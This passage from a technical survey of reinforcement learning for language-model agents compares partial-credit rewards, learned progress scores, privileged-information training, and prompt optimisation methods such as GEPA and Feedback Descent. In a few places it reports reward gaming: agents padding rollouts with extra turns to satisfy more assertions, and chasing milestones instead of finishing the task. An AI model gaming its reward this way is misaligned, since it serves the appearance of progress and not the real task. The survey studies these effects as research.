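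The developers also tracked the number of turns, because an agent can prolong a rollout to satisfy more assertions. In the 27-billion-parameter runs, turn counts grew out of control, and they still passed 50 with an additive length penalty. In the main run, the average rose from 10.4 turns to about 21 and then levelled off. But on the benchmark, T1 averaged 94.4 turns, up from 31.5 before reinforcement learning, and it used between 164 and 473 turns on six tasks it failed to solve. The paper also gives a limit of 60 turns for its evaluations, so these figures cannot all describe the same set-up.

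An agent can take more turns for reasons other than reward farming. In one run, 98.3% of the agent's attempts to summarise its full history failed because of a configuration error. The agent forgot what it had done and repeated it, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. A length penalty would not have fixed the configuration error.

Some partial progress never receives a score because the trainer cancels the slowest rollouts. To save time, it starts about 560 and keeps only the first 512 to finish. The cancelled rollouts are disproportionately attempts at the hardest tasks, the ones partial credit was supposed to help with.

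### Learned progress scores for web agents

Many websites have no assertions to count, so Wang and colleagues trained a model to estimate progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro divides each task into milestones. To post a question on a forum, for example, the agent must open the right forum, start a new post, write it and submit it. Gemini marks the step at which a rollout reaches each milestone, and the progress labels rise in a straight line between them. If a nine-step rollout reaches its three milestones at steps 2, 4 and 9, the label is 0.5 at step 3 and rises from 0.67 at step 4 to 1 at step 9.

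A progress model $P$ learns to predict these labels from successful rollouts. The method, called MiRA, then changes the reward to

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\left[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\right].$$

The milestones are an informative but imperfect guide to success. Of the rollouts that completed every milestone, 79% succeeded. However, only 60% of successful rollouts completed them all, because some took another valid route.

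The formula resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because the final potential is not zero and the formula leaves out $\gamma$, even though MiRA discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a failed rollout that ends with a progress score of 0.75 can keep a bonus of up to 0.225. An agent that gains 0.25 of progress and loses it on the next step receives a net bonus of 0.3 × (0.25 − 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.0075. Both amounts are small compared with the reward of 1 for success. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) said in an earlier version that its use of milestones was guaranteed not to bias the agent against its real goal, but the later version says there is no such guarantee.

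On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 web tasks, MiRA raised a 12-billion-parameter model from 30.9% after supervised training to 43.0%. Without the progress score, the same method levelled off at about 35%. This comparison is better evidence than the one between T1's runs, because the researchers removed only the progress score and averaged three runs. On the full benchmark of 812 tasks, MiRA scored 30.4%, compared with 24.0% for WebRL, an earlier method with a matched training budget. The lead over WebRL was smaller with an eight-billion-parameter model (41.2% to 38.8%, each with a standard error of just over one point).

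Part of the gain may come from information in Gemini's milestones about how to do the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 23.0% of the tasks itself, so a model can apparently produce useful milestones for tasks it usually fails.

Success depends heavily on $\alpha$, the weight on progress. In a separate set of tuning runs, the success rate was 30.9% with no bonus, 36.4% with $\alpha = 0.3$ and 25.5% with $\alpha = 0.8$. The largest bonus did worse than none, which fits the loss of the guarantee, as the agent learned to reach milestones at the expense of finishing the task.

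### Dense and sparse rewards on the same task

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, isolated the effect of a finer score by changing only the reward. They used TravelPlanner, in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. The itinerary must follow commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and meet the user's constraints, such as a budget. They trained models of three sizes with GRPO and four rewards:

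- The dense reward adds up the share of rules met in each of the two categories, a bonus for each category fully met and a bonus for complete success.
- The semi-sparse reward keeps only the bonuses.
- The sparse reward is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise.
- The staged reward starts dense, then becomes semi-sparse and finally sparse.

All four come once, after the agent has written its itinerary, so the experiment does not test more frequent scores. The table gives the success rate on 1,000 travel tasks, then the average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks that the researchers did not use for training.

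| Reward | 1.5B, travel | 1.5B, questions | 3B, travel | 3B, questions | 7B, travel | 7B, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 30.7% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 24.3% | 47.0% | 31.6% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 25.6% | 48.2% | 34.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 21.8% | 46.6% | 31.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 16.9% | 49.9% | 35.0% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

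Wu and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards are suboptimal and that small models need staged ones, but the differences are too small to support these conclusions firmly. The sparse reward scored 1.1 to 3.3 points below the best reward at every model size, while reinforcement learning with any of the four rewards added at least 23 points. At 7B, the dense reward beat the sparse one by 1.9 points, but with 1,000 test tasks, sampling error alone is about 2 points. The tables also give no error bars for differences between training runs.

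A sparse reward probably did well here because the models already succeeded sometimes. At a success rate of 19.7%, all eight attempts in a group would fail only 17% of the time if every task were equally hard. Many of T1's training tasks were much less likely to be solved, so a finer score could help more. The tasks here were also much shorter than T1's, with an average of about nine tool calls in the examples used for supervised training.

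A finer score did not make up for a bad choice of training tasks. With the staged reward, the 3B model reached 25.9% when trained only on hard requests and 49.9% when trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones.

At 7B, the dense reward gave the best travel-planning score but lowered accuracy on question answering, which was outside the training domain, from 41.9% to 36.7%. The semi-sparse reward raised it slightly. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the details of travel planning. That may be right, but the sparse reward contains no such details and also lowered accuracy, to 38.7%. On the same questions, the dense reward did better than the sparse one at 1.5B, and the two tied at 3B. The 7B result is a good reason to test agents outside their training domain, but it doesn't establish that denser rewards generalise worse.

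### What a score at every step leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate score at every step shows only how good each action was. On the eight-part machine, the −1/2 for the second test marks it as a mistake but does not show which test would have been better. Of the 256 sets of parts the agent could have chosen, 96 would have halved the candidates, and it has to find one of those by trying again.

Progress scores used in practice are much coarser than this. MiRA's labels rise by the same amount at every step between two milestones, whether the agent did something necessary or scrolled aimlessly.

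Scores based on visible results also fail to measure the value of information. If an agent read a log file and discovered the cause of a bug, T1's count of passed assertions would stay the same, even if the trainer ran the verifier on every turn. To reward the agent for reading the file, an evaluator would have to know the cause of the bug or be able to tell what the agent had learned.

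## Can a teacher who sees the hidden state train an agent who does not?

The trainer often knows things the agent doesn't. A person who plants a bug in a program knows where it is, and a simulator keeps a complete record of its state. Researchers call information "privileged" if it is available in training but not when the agent is in use. AReW and HiMPO already depend on such information, since both check an agent's steps against the correct answer.

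Training can use the hidden state in three main ways. In expert distillation, the agent learns to copy a teacher policy that has access to the state. In asymmetric actor-critic methods, the value function receives the state but the policy does not. A trainer can also add hints or facts about the state to the agent's observations during training and remove them afterwards.

### Copying a teacher that never tests

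Expert distillation first trains a teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning on the full state, which avoids the difficulties of hidden state. The agent, called the student, then learns by supervised training to predict the teacher's action from what the student can see.

Imitating such a teacher fails on the eight-part machine. A teacher that sees the fault replaces the right part at once and never runs a test. The student has no evidence at that point, and across many rollouts it sees the teacher replace each of the eight parts equally often. Its best prediction is 1/8 for each part, so it replaces a part at random and succeeds one time in eight. More data from the same teacher would not help.

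Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general rule. If the student observes $o$ and the true state is $s$, a perfect imitator learns the policy

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \mid o\right],$$

which is the teacher's policy averaged over all the states that fit the observation. A language model that learns from a copy of itself that has seen the answer faces the same averaging.

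Imitation can even leave a student worse off than no training. In an example called Poisoned Doors, one door opens with a fixed code and always gives a reward of 1. The other doors need no code. One of them gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the good one changes every time. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it. With four doors in total, the imitator picks at random among the three without a code and averages −2/3. It never tries the door with the code, so later reinforcement learning has to undo the imitation before it can find the code by chance.

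If the student has already run some tests, however, the teacher's actions averaged over the remaining possibilities give exactly the belief the student should hold. Imitation can therefore teach an agent to interpret test results, though not to run tests. An agent that rarely acts on test results gains little from better tests. If imitation had already taught it to act on them every time, switching from useless tests to tests that halve the possibilities would raise its success rate from 12.5% to 100%, a difference reinforcement learning could easily detect.

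ADVISOR, a method proposed by Weihs and colleagues, trains an auxiliary policy to copy the teacher from the student's observations, then measures how far the copy is from the teacher in each situation. The student imitates the teacher where this gap is small and learns from the reward where it is large. On the machine, the gap is 3 bits before any test and shrinks by one bit with each halving test, so the student would learn its opening moves from the reward and its final replacement mostly from the teacher. It would still have to discover the tests by trial and error. ADVISOR outperformed imitation, reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a set of navigation and coordination tasks.

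### When imitation works

Copying the teacher can fail even when there is nothing to test. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) construct a one-step task with two states and two actions in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. If the observation is right 75% of the time, a perfect imitator falls short of the best possible policy by nearly 1/8 of the maximum reward. The imitator reproduces how often the teacher picks each action, which need not be the best choice for an agent that is unsure of the state.

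They also prove that expert distillation is efficient in both data and computation under what they call the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must reveal the first state. After that, the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the current state. The student can then track the state exactly and do what the teacher would do. The condition covers tasks in which every observation can come from only one state, and tasks in which some number of recent observations determines the current state. The eight-part machine fails the first requirement, because nothing the agent sees before testing identifies the fault.

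Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, relax this to tasks where the student can nearly work out the state. They define the decodability error at step $h$ as

$$e_h = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \max_s b_h(s)\right],$$

where $b_h(s)$ is the correct belief in state $s$. This is the probability that the student's best guess at the state is wrong. With halving tests on the machine, it goes from 7/8 to 3/4, 1/2 and finally 0. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, a student that acts as the teacher would in a state drawn from its belief scores at most $2\sum_h e_h$ below the teacher.

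Whether these errors stay small depends on how random the environment is. Suppose each observation identifies the state, except that with a small probability $\delta$ the observation could be anything. If the state changes deterministically, evidence accumulates, and the student's total loss is at most a constant times $\delta$, however long the task. If the state changes at random, old observations go out of date. In the worst case, the student misjudges the state with probability of about $\delta$ at every step, however much it remembers, and over $H$ steps its behaviour can differ from the teacher's by an amount proportional to $\delta H$. Plain reinforcement learning handles that worst case easily, because it does not train the student to match a teacher that knows the state.

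Limited memory adds up to $2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$ to a student's loss in the deterministic case, where $S$ is the number of states and $L$ is the number of observations the student remembers. With 100 states, 100 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only when $L$ reaches seven. The experiments mostly used $L = 3$, so the theorem explains the pattern of results but does not guarantee it.

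Those experiments trained a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid to move. The teacher saw the full state, while the student saw only the last few frames. Without added randomness, DAgger was the best method on all three tasks. In DAgger, the student acts and the teacher labels each situation with the action it would have taken. DAgger also converged faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the teacher. Copying recordings of the teacher was competitive for the walker but worse for the dog and the humanoid.

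Song and colleagues then added random noise to the motors. As the noise grew, reinforcement learning generally gained on DAgger and overtook it at the higher levels. A longer memory sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger. Both results fit the theory. A direct check was less successful. Their estimate of how much is lost by using a short memory was highest for the dog, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best score on that task.

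The best-performing teacher did not always produce the best student. When students faced a motor noise of 0.2, some teachers trained with more noise produced better students, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. Such a teacher tends to act similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses them. None of these tasks requires the agent to take extra actions to gather information, so they don't test for the failure seen on the eight-part machine.

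### Letting only the value function see the state

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) gave the full state to the value function and only camera images to the policy. The policy can run without the full state because the value function is used only during training. In the paper's experiments, a DAgger student learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower score, possibly because its teacher relied on facts that the images did not show.

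A privileged value function can reward testing in cases where a privileged teacher cannot. For example, suppose the fault is in part 5 or part 6 and one test is left. The table gives the chance of success for each action.

| Action | If the fault is in part 5 | If the fault is in part 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace part 5 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Replace part 6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Test part 5, then replace the faulty part | 1 | 1 | 1 |

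The teacher always knows which column applies, and in either column a replacement does as well as a test. The student must act the same way in both columns. Its policy-gradient updates average the values of its own actions across them, and the test has the higher average. Imitation instead averages the teacher's best actions.

For this to work, the value function also needs the agent's history. Suppose the state consists of the faulty part and the number of tests left, and the fault is in part 6. With one test left, the agent can test part 5 or run a useless test of all eight parts. Both lead to the same state, a fault in part 6 and no tests left, so a value function given only the state must assign both the same value. If the trainer credits each action with the change in predicted value, the informative test gets no more credit than the useless one. A value function also given the history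 would predict 1 after the informative test and 1/2 after the useless one.

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that state-only values are generally biased, and that for an agent with memory they may not even be well defined. The same state can follow many different histories, and how the agent will behave next depends on which one occurred. With the history included, the bias disappears, because

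$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\left[V(h, s)\right].$$

For example, suppose no tests are left and the agent replaces part 5 with probability 0.8 and part 6 with probability 0.2. Its value is 0.8 if the fault is in part 5 and 0.2 if it is in part 6. These average to 1/2, the correct value given what the agent knows. The same holds for $Q$, so the average policy update is the same as with an exact history-based value function. The state-only bias arises when the trainer uses predictions in place of later rewards. If it used the full final return and subtracted the state's value only as a baseline, there would be no bias, but more noise.

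Baisero and Amato compared the methods on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs each. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent must choose between two exits and can learn which one is good only by first visiting a priest elsewhere. Only the value function with both history and state led to a solution. At the fork between the exits, it gave a higher value to an agent that had visited the priest, while the state-only value function gave the same value either way. The state-only version was competitive on only one of the eight tasks.

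Training with privileged information does not solve the exploration problem. Cai and colleagues prove that, under common assumptions about computational hardness, the standard form of this method can still need more than a polynomial number of rollouts, even when observations are fairly informative.

### Why the state helps, and how much of it to show

The history-based value is already the right quantity, so it is not obvious why the state should help. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state is a convenient summary, so the value can be estimated without interpreting a long history. They argue that, in theory, a random state drawn from the agent's belief would work as well as the true one.

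Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, give a stronger reason for agents that remember only a summary $z$ of their history, as most do. They show that a value function that sees only $z$ can settle on wrong values when it learns each prediction from the next one, and that adding the state fixes this. Their method trains the policy to maximize

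$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{A(s, z, a)}{\beta}\right)\log \pi(a \mid z)\right],$$

where $A$ is the privileged advantage and $\beta$ sets how selective the training is. This looks like imitation, but the actions come from demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, not from a teacher chosen for its view of the state. If $\beta$ is 0.25, an action with an advantage of +1/4 gets about seven times the weight of one with −1/4, so useful searches become more common.

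In one task, a robot with a wrist camera had to search a cluttered scene for an object. During training, the value function also received an image mask marking the object's location. Hu and colleagues report that training with extra sensors gave better results across eight simulated and real tasks than plain imitation or the same method without those sensors.

A trainer seldom has the complete state of a real environment. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that it isn't necessary. If $i$ is any signal that depends on the current state, then

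$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{i \mid h}\left[V(h, i)\right],$$

so a value function that sees the history and $i$ leaves the average update unchanged. The signal could be an extra camera, part of the state or even a privileged teacher's recommended action. The value function can use that recommendation without the student copying it.

An unbiased signal may still be useless, so Ebi and colleagues propose two ways to choose a signal. Before training, the trainer can remove from both the signal and the return whatever the history and action predict, then test whether the remainders are related. After training, the trainer can check whether the signal made the value function's predictions more accurate.

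One paper tested partial privileged signals in an artificial environment with five state features, where the agent saw the first two and the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. Giving the value function those four features produced a total return of 123,000 over training, compared with 119,000 for all five and 106,000 with no privileged signal. The standard deviation across ten runs was about 18,000, so these results don't show whether four features are better than five. In twelve benchmark tasks, partial signals often matched or beat the full state, but for six of those tasks the paper plots only the best version of its own method.

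For language-model agents, *SWEET-RL* (2025) trains a value function that scores each turn using information the agent lacks. Success and win rates were 6 percentage points higher than with other leading methods on ColBench, a set of collaborative programming and web-design tasks. *SWEET-RL* attributes the gain to both the extra information and its training objective, so the result does not show how much the information helps on its own.

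### Guidance in the agent's own observations

*Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) puts the extra information into what the agent reads. Its Feedback-Enriched Environments do not change the task or the reward, but they add two kinds of text. Action guidance suggests what to do next, and observation enrichment reveals facts about the state, such as which subgoals the agent has completed.

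A pilot study in SciWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, compared when to add suggested actions and when to add information about the state. Rollouts lasted up to 15 steps, and the added text appeared with probability one half. Suggested actions helped most at steps 1–3 and early in training, while state information helped most at steps 6–10 and late in training. The main experiments therefore used suggested actions for the first 100 training steps and state information for the next 100.

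The agent was tested on new tasks in the ordinary environments, without guidance. Training had no final stage without guidance, but the agent had practised without it about half the time. The second benchmark was the multi-turn part of BFCL, in which an agent serves a user by calling software tools. For this benchmark, the agents trained with file-system and vehicle-control tools and were tested with trading and travel-booking tools.

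The table compares ordinary and enriched training for two sizes of Qwen3 and three variants of group-based training. "Missing details" refers to BFCL requests that lack information the agent needs. The average covers SciWorld and four kinds of BFCL task.

| Model and method | SciWorld, ordinary | SciWorld, enriched | Missing details, ordinary | Missing details, enriched | Average, ordinary | Average, enriched |
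|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 28.9% | 34.4% | 32% | 30% | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| 4B, DAPO | 34.4% | 39.1% | 41% | 34% | 43.9% | 47.8% |
| 4B, GSPO | 34.4% | 39.8% | 25% | 22% | 36.5% | 38.6% |
| 8B, GRPO | 43.8% | 49.2% | 37% | 38% | 46.8% | 47.4% |
| 8B, DAPO | 50.0% | 51.6% | 34% | 34% | 45.8% | 48.1% |
| 8B, GSPO | 53.9% | 60.9% | 27% | 34% | 41.8% | 46.4% |

Enriched training raised the average score in all six comparisons, by 2.8 points overall, and the SciWorld score improved in each one. Each gain in the average is small, and every score is the highest from tests run every five training steps, so the consistency across comparisons is better evidence than any single result. However, the SciWorld suggestions come from expert solutions, and the paper doesn't test the obvious alternative of using those solutions as supervised training data.

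Yuan and colleagues suggest that guidance may make agents too ready to act when they should ask for missing information. This fits the smaller model's results, which got worse on requests with missing details under all three methods. The larger model's results did not get worse under any of them, so this side effect is uncertain.

The content of the hints probably matters more than their number. On the eight-part machine, an agent given the hint "replace part 6" would succeed without learning anything it could use later, while an agent given "test parts 1 to 4" would see a strategy that works without help. One of the paper's SciWorld hints is to look around, pick up a seed jar and look around again, so at least some of the guidance demonstrates how to gather information.

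Guidance also has to be the same for every rollout in a GRPO group. Otherwise, a rollout can score higher than the others because of its hint rather than its choices. When Yuan and colleagues varied guidance within groups, test scores swung sharply during training.

To test whether the added information had lasting effects, the researchers asked models to predict the output of file-system commands. Models from enriched training increasingly predicted that the output would include the current folder's path, as it had in training. This is weak evidence that they had learned to keep track of the path, because the ordinary environment doesn't print it, so the prediction is wrong there. The test scores are better evidence that the models retained something useful after the guidance was removed.

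On AppWorld's simulated apps, enriched feedback did not help. Neither model earned a single positive reward in training, with or without it.

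## What can written feedback teach that a score cannot?

The guidance in Feedback-Enriched Environments reached the agent while it was still working. An evaluator can also write feedback after an attempt ends, and ordinary training already produces much of this text. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a compiler prints an error message before the trainer records a reward of 0. Most training methods discard the message and keep only the reward.

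The table sorts evaluator outputs by the information they add to a plain pass or fail.

| Output | Example | Added information |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | "Line 40: total is not defined" | Where the program stopped |
| Report of each test | Seven of ten tests pass, with the names of the other three | Which requirements the attempt missed |
| Rubric judgements | "Answers the question: yes. Cites a source: no." | Which criteria the attempt met, including ones no program can check |
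| Comparison with reasons | "The second version is better because it handles empty files" | Which changes to keep |
| Critique | "Your second test repeated the first" | What caused the failure, and often how to fix it |
| Corrected solution | A complete attempt that works | What to do instead, though not always why |

On the eight-part machine, a report naming the faulty part gives 3 bits of information, compared with 0.19 bits from a failed replacement. But those 3 bits are useless on the next machine, where a different part may be faulty.

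Suppose an agent always tests parts 1 to 4 and then parts 1 and 2. The second test is wasted whenever the first answer is no, so the agent succeeds only three times in four, even if it plays perfectly afterwards. An agent that learned the right lesson from the critique "your second test repeated the first" would repair every later machine, even though the critique gives no information about which part is faulty.

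The agent also has to work out how far the lesson applies. If it decided never to test a part twice, it could no longer use the halving strategy, which may test parts 5 and 6 together and then part 5 alone.

### A theory of learning from text

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which an agent can learn from text alone. At each step, the agent chooses an action, reads feedback, and earns a reward that it never sees. The agent's regret is the total amount by which its rewards fall short of the best possible.

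The agent reasons about hypotheses, which are texts that fully describe how the environment rewards actions and what feedback it gives on them, such as "the code is 402917, and the lock reports the first wrong digit". A hypothesis verifier gives a loss $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ between 0 and 1, which measures how badly hypothesis $\eta$ fits feedback $o$ on action $a$. A loss of 0 means only that the feedback does not contradict the hypothesis.

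The paper measures how far feedback reduces uncertainty about reward with a quantity called the transfer eluder dimension. A new action $a$ depends on past actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if any two hypotheses that the past feedback can barely tell apart also predict nearly the same reward for $a$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \eta'}\left[\ell(a_i, o, \eta)\right] - \ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\right) \le \epsilon^2 \;\Rightarrow\; |r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| \le \epsilon.$$

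Here $r_\eta(a)$ is the reward that $\eta$ predicts for action $a$, and the average is over the feedback that $\eta'$ would produce. The term $\ell^{\min}$ is the lowest average loss any hypothesis could get on that feedback, so each bracket measures how much worse $\eta$ fits than the best hypothesis. The dimension is the length of the longest list of actions in which no action depends on the ones before it. Roughly, it counts how many times in a row an agent could still be unsure of its next reward.

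Xu and colleagues calculate the dimension for a problem with $L$ steps and $S$ options per step, where the reward is 1 only if every step is correct. The last column of the table shows the most attempts a careful agent could need to open a six-digit lock under each of the same four kinds of feedback, including the attempt that opens it.

| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Dimension grows as | Attempts for a six-digit lock |
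|---|---|---|
| It was wrong | $S^L$ | 1,000,000 |
| The position of the first mistake | $SL$ | 55 |
| The correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 7 |
| The whole solution | Constant | 2 |

Informative feedback has an exponential advantage here because knowing the position of the first mistake lets the agent solve the lock one digit at a time, as the green lamp did on the lock with 20 choices.

The paper's algorithm, HELiX, works by elimination. After each piece of feedback, it keeps the hypotheses whose average loss is close to the lowest. If one action is the best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it acts on the hypothesis that promises the highest reward. Over $T$ attempts, its regret is at most about

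$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\sqrt{d},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension and $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses the verifier can tell apart. Under this bound, halving the average shortfall per attempt takes 16 times as many attempts. If the verifier's loss is a squared error, it takes only four times as many.

The guarantee needs three assumptions:

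- One of the hypotheses is true, and the agent can work out the reward that each hypothesis predicts for each action.
- The agent can tell how well a hypothesis fits a piece of feedback.
- The feedback is unbiased, so on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other.

A critic that regularly identified the wrong step as the mistake could violate the third assumption, and the agent might then discard the true hypothesis. Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, learning from text is no harder than learning from reward if the feedback distinguishes any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. But the measure can overstate the difficulty. It can be infinite when the feedback identifies the best action but reveals nothing about rewards, even though HELiX solves that problem in one step.

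The language-model version of HELiX samples several lines of reasoning as hypotheses, generates the best action under each, and uses a model to score every action under every hypothesis. In Battleship and Minesweeper, it earned more reward than a model that followed a single line of reasoning. However, both agents received the same text, so the experiment tests HELiX's way of exploring, not the advantage of text over reward. It is also unclear whether language models satisfy HELiX's assumptions, since their sampled hypotheses may be too similar or may not fit the feedback.

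### Feedback Descent

Written feedback can be put to use without changing a model's weights, by having a language model revise some other text, such as a prompt, a program or the written formula of a molecule. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, do this in a simple loop:

1. An editing model reads the best version so far and the accumulated feedback, then writes a new version.
2. An evaluator compares the two versions and returns a preference with reasons.
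3. The loop stores the reasons whichever version won, and keeps the winner as the best version.

In their main experiment, the loop searched for drug-like molecules that bind strongly to one of six proteins. If a docking program estimates the binding strength as $b$, and $q$ rates drug-likeness from 0 to 1, the score is

$$s = b - 10\,(1 - q).$$

A blog post about this work, Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, compares two molecules. The first scores 5.04 ($b = 6.8$, $q = 0.824$) and the second scores 4.24 ($b = 7.1$, $q = 0.714$). Although the first scores higher, the evaluator's report shows that it binds more weakly because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps the second attach to the protein. A chemist would try adding an amine to the first molecule, an idea that could not be worked out from the two scores.

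Feedback Descent averaged 9.91 across the six proteins, compared with 8.90 for REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method designed for molecules, and 9.46 for the best other method. For three proteins, it found a molecule that scored higher than any of the 260,000 compounds in a reference database. According to the blog post, Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls than REINVENT on average.

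The comparison with REINVENT does not isolate the effect of written feedback. Besides that feedback, the editing model had a description of the protein, data on similar known compounds, and whatever chemistry it had learned in pretraining, while REINVENT learned from the score.

For images, the editing model wrote drawing code, and another model judged the pictures by criteria such as anatomical realism. After five rounds of revision, the pictures usually beat those from a model that had only read the judge's criteria. Win rates in these 20 comparisons ranged from 50% to 100%, and 18 were above 80%. The judge's preferences also guided the revisions, so the win rates measure how well the pictures suited the judge, and people might not prefer them.

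Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for written feedback. Suppose a design has $d$ adjustable features. In their example, picking the best of $N$ random designs leaves an expected shortfall that shrinks no faster than about $N^{-2/d}$. With 20 features, halving the shortfall takes about 1,000 times as many designs. If each comment pointed, on average, in the direction of steepest improvement, the number of revisions needed would not depend on $d$. But if each comment covered only one feature chosen at random, that number would grow in proportion to $d$.

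### GEPA and its comparison with GRPO

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, revises the prompts of a system that makes one or more calls to a language model. In each round, it picks a prompt from a pool and runs it on a few training tasks. A second model reads the full record of those attempts, along with the scores and any text from the evaluator, then rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better than the old one on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a validation set.

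GEPA's results depend heavily on how it chooses which prompt to revise. It considers prompts that are the best on at least one validation task, and favours those that lead on many. On four benchmarks with the open model Qwen3-8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the top-scoring prompt. Both methods used the same kind of feedback, so about half of GEPA's gain there came from the selection rule.

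Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which trained the same model's weights on 24,000 rollouts per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting help from another model without leaking private details) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
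| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher on average and used about a sixth as many rollouts. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, but that prompt improved the score by less than 2 points.

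Nearly all of GEPA's average lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to search for documents in several rounds. On HotpotQA, the original prompt for the second search was just an instruction to write a query. GEPA's version, written for another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, included instructions to look for the missing information and not to rephrase the question. One short instruction can convey this strategy for gathering information, while GRPO would have had to find it by chance and then reinforce it with a score for the final answer.

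GEPA differs from GRPO in two ways in this comparison, since it uses richer feedback and edits a prompt instead of weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that researchers should separate the effects of these differences. It also cites a later study of a simpler prompt-search method, in which GRPO did better on some tasks. In the original experiment, GRPO was a weak baseline on HotpotQA, where 24,000 rollouts raised its score by only one point.

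GEPA's selection scheme may not be essential if the feedback is good enough. Feedback Descent keeps only the best prompt, but it averaged 62.4% on HotpotQA, HoVer, PUPA and IFBench with Qwen3-8B, compared with GEPA's 61.3%. With GPT-4.1 Mini, Feedback Descent averaged 66.6% and GEPA 67.0%.

### Later tests of GEPA

Newer models benefit less consistently. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two recent reasoning models. On 250 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. DeepSeek improved mainly by giving complete, correctly formatted answers more often, while Qwen got more of the mathematics right.

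Neither model improved on HotpotQA. For Qwen, GEPA found nothing better than the one-line prompt it started with. This contradicts the original result less directly than it seems to, because this version of the test gave the model ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, so there was no search step for GEPA to improve.

Giummarra and colleagues also show why a gain on the validation set may disappear. If an optimiser tries $k$ prompts on $n$ tasks and none is really better than the original, the best one will still appear to be better by roughly

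$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score differences between tasks. In the DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, GEPA tried nine prompts on 100 tasks, so luck alone could produce a gain of about 3.8 points. The observed gain was 1.3 points, and it vanished on new questions.

Other results on hard problems are also discouraging. In *p1* (2026), which presents a rival method, GEPA's prompts barely changed scores on competition mathematics. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that structured prompt search gave frontier reasoning models no statistically significant gain in accuracy, and argues that such search cannot supply knowledge a model lacks.

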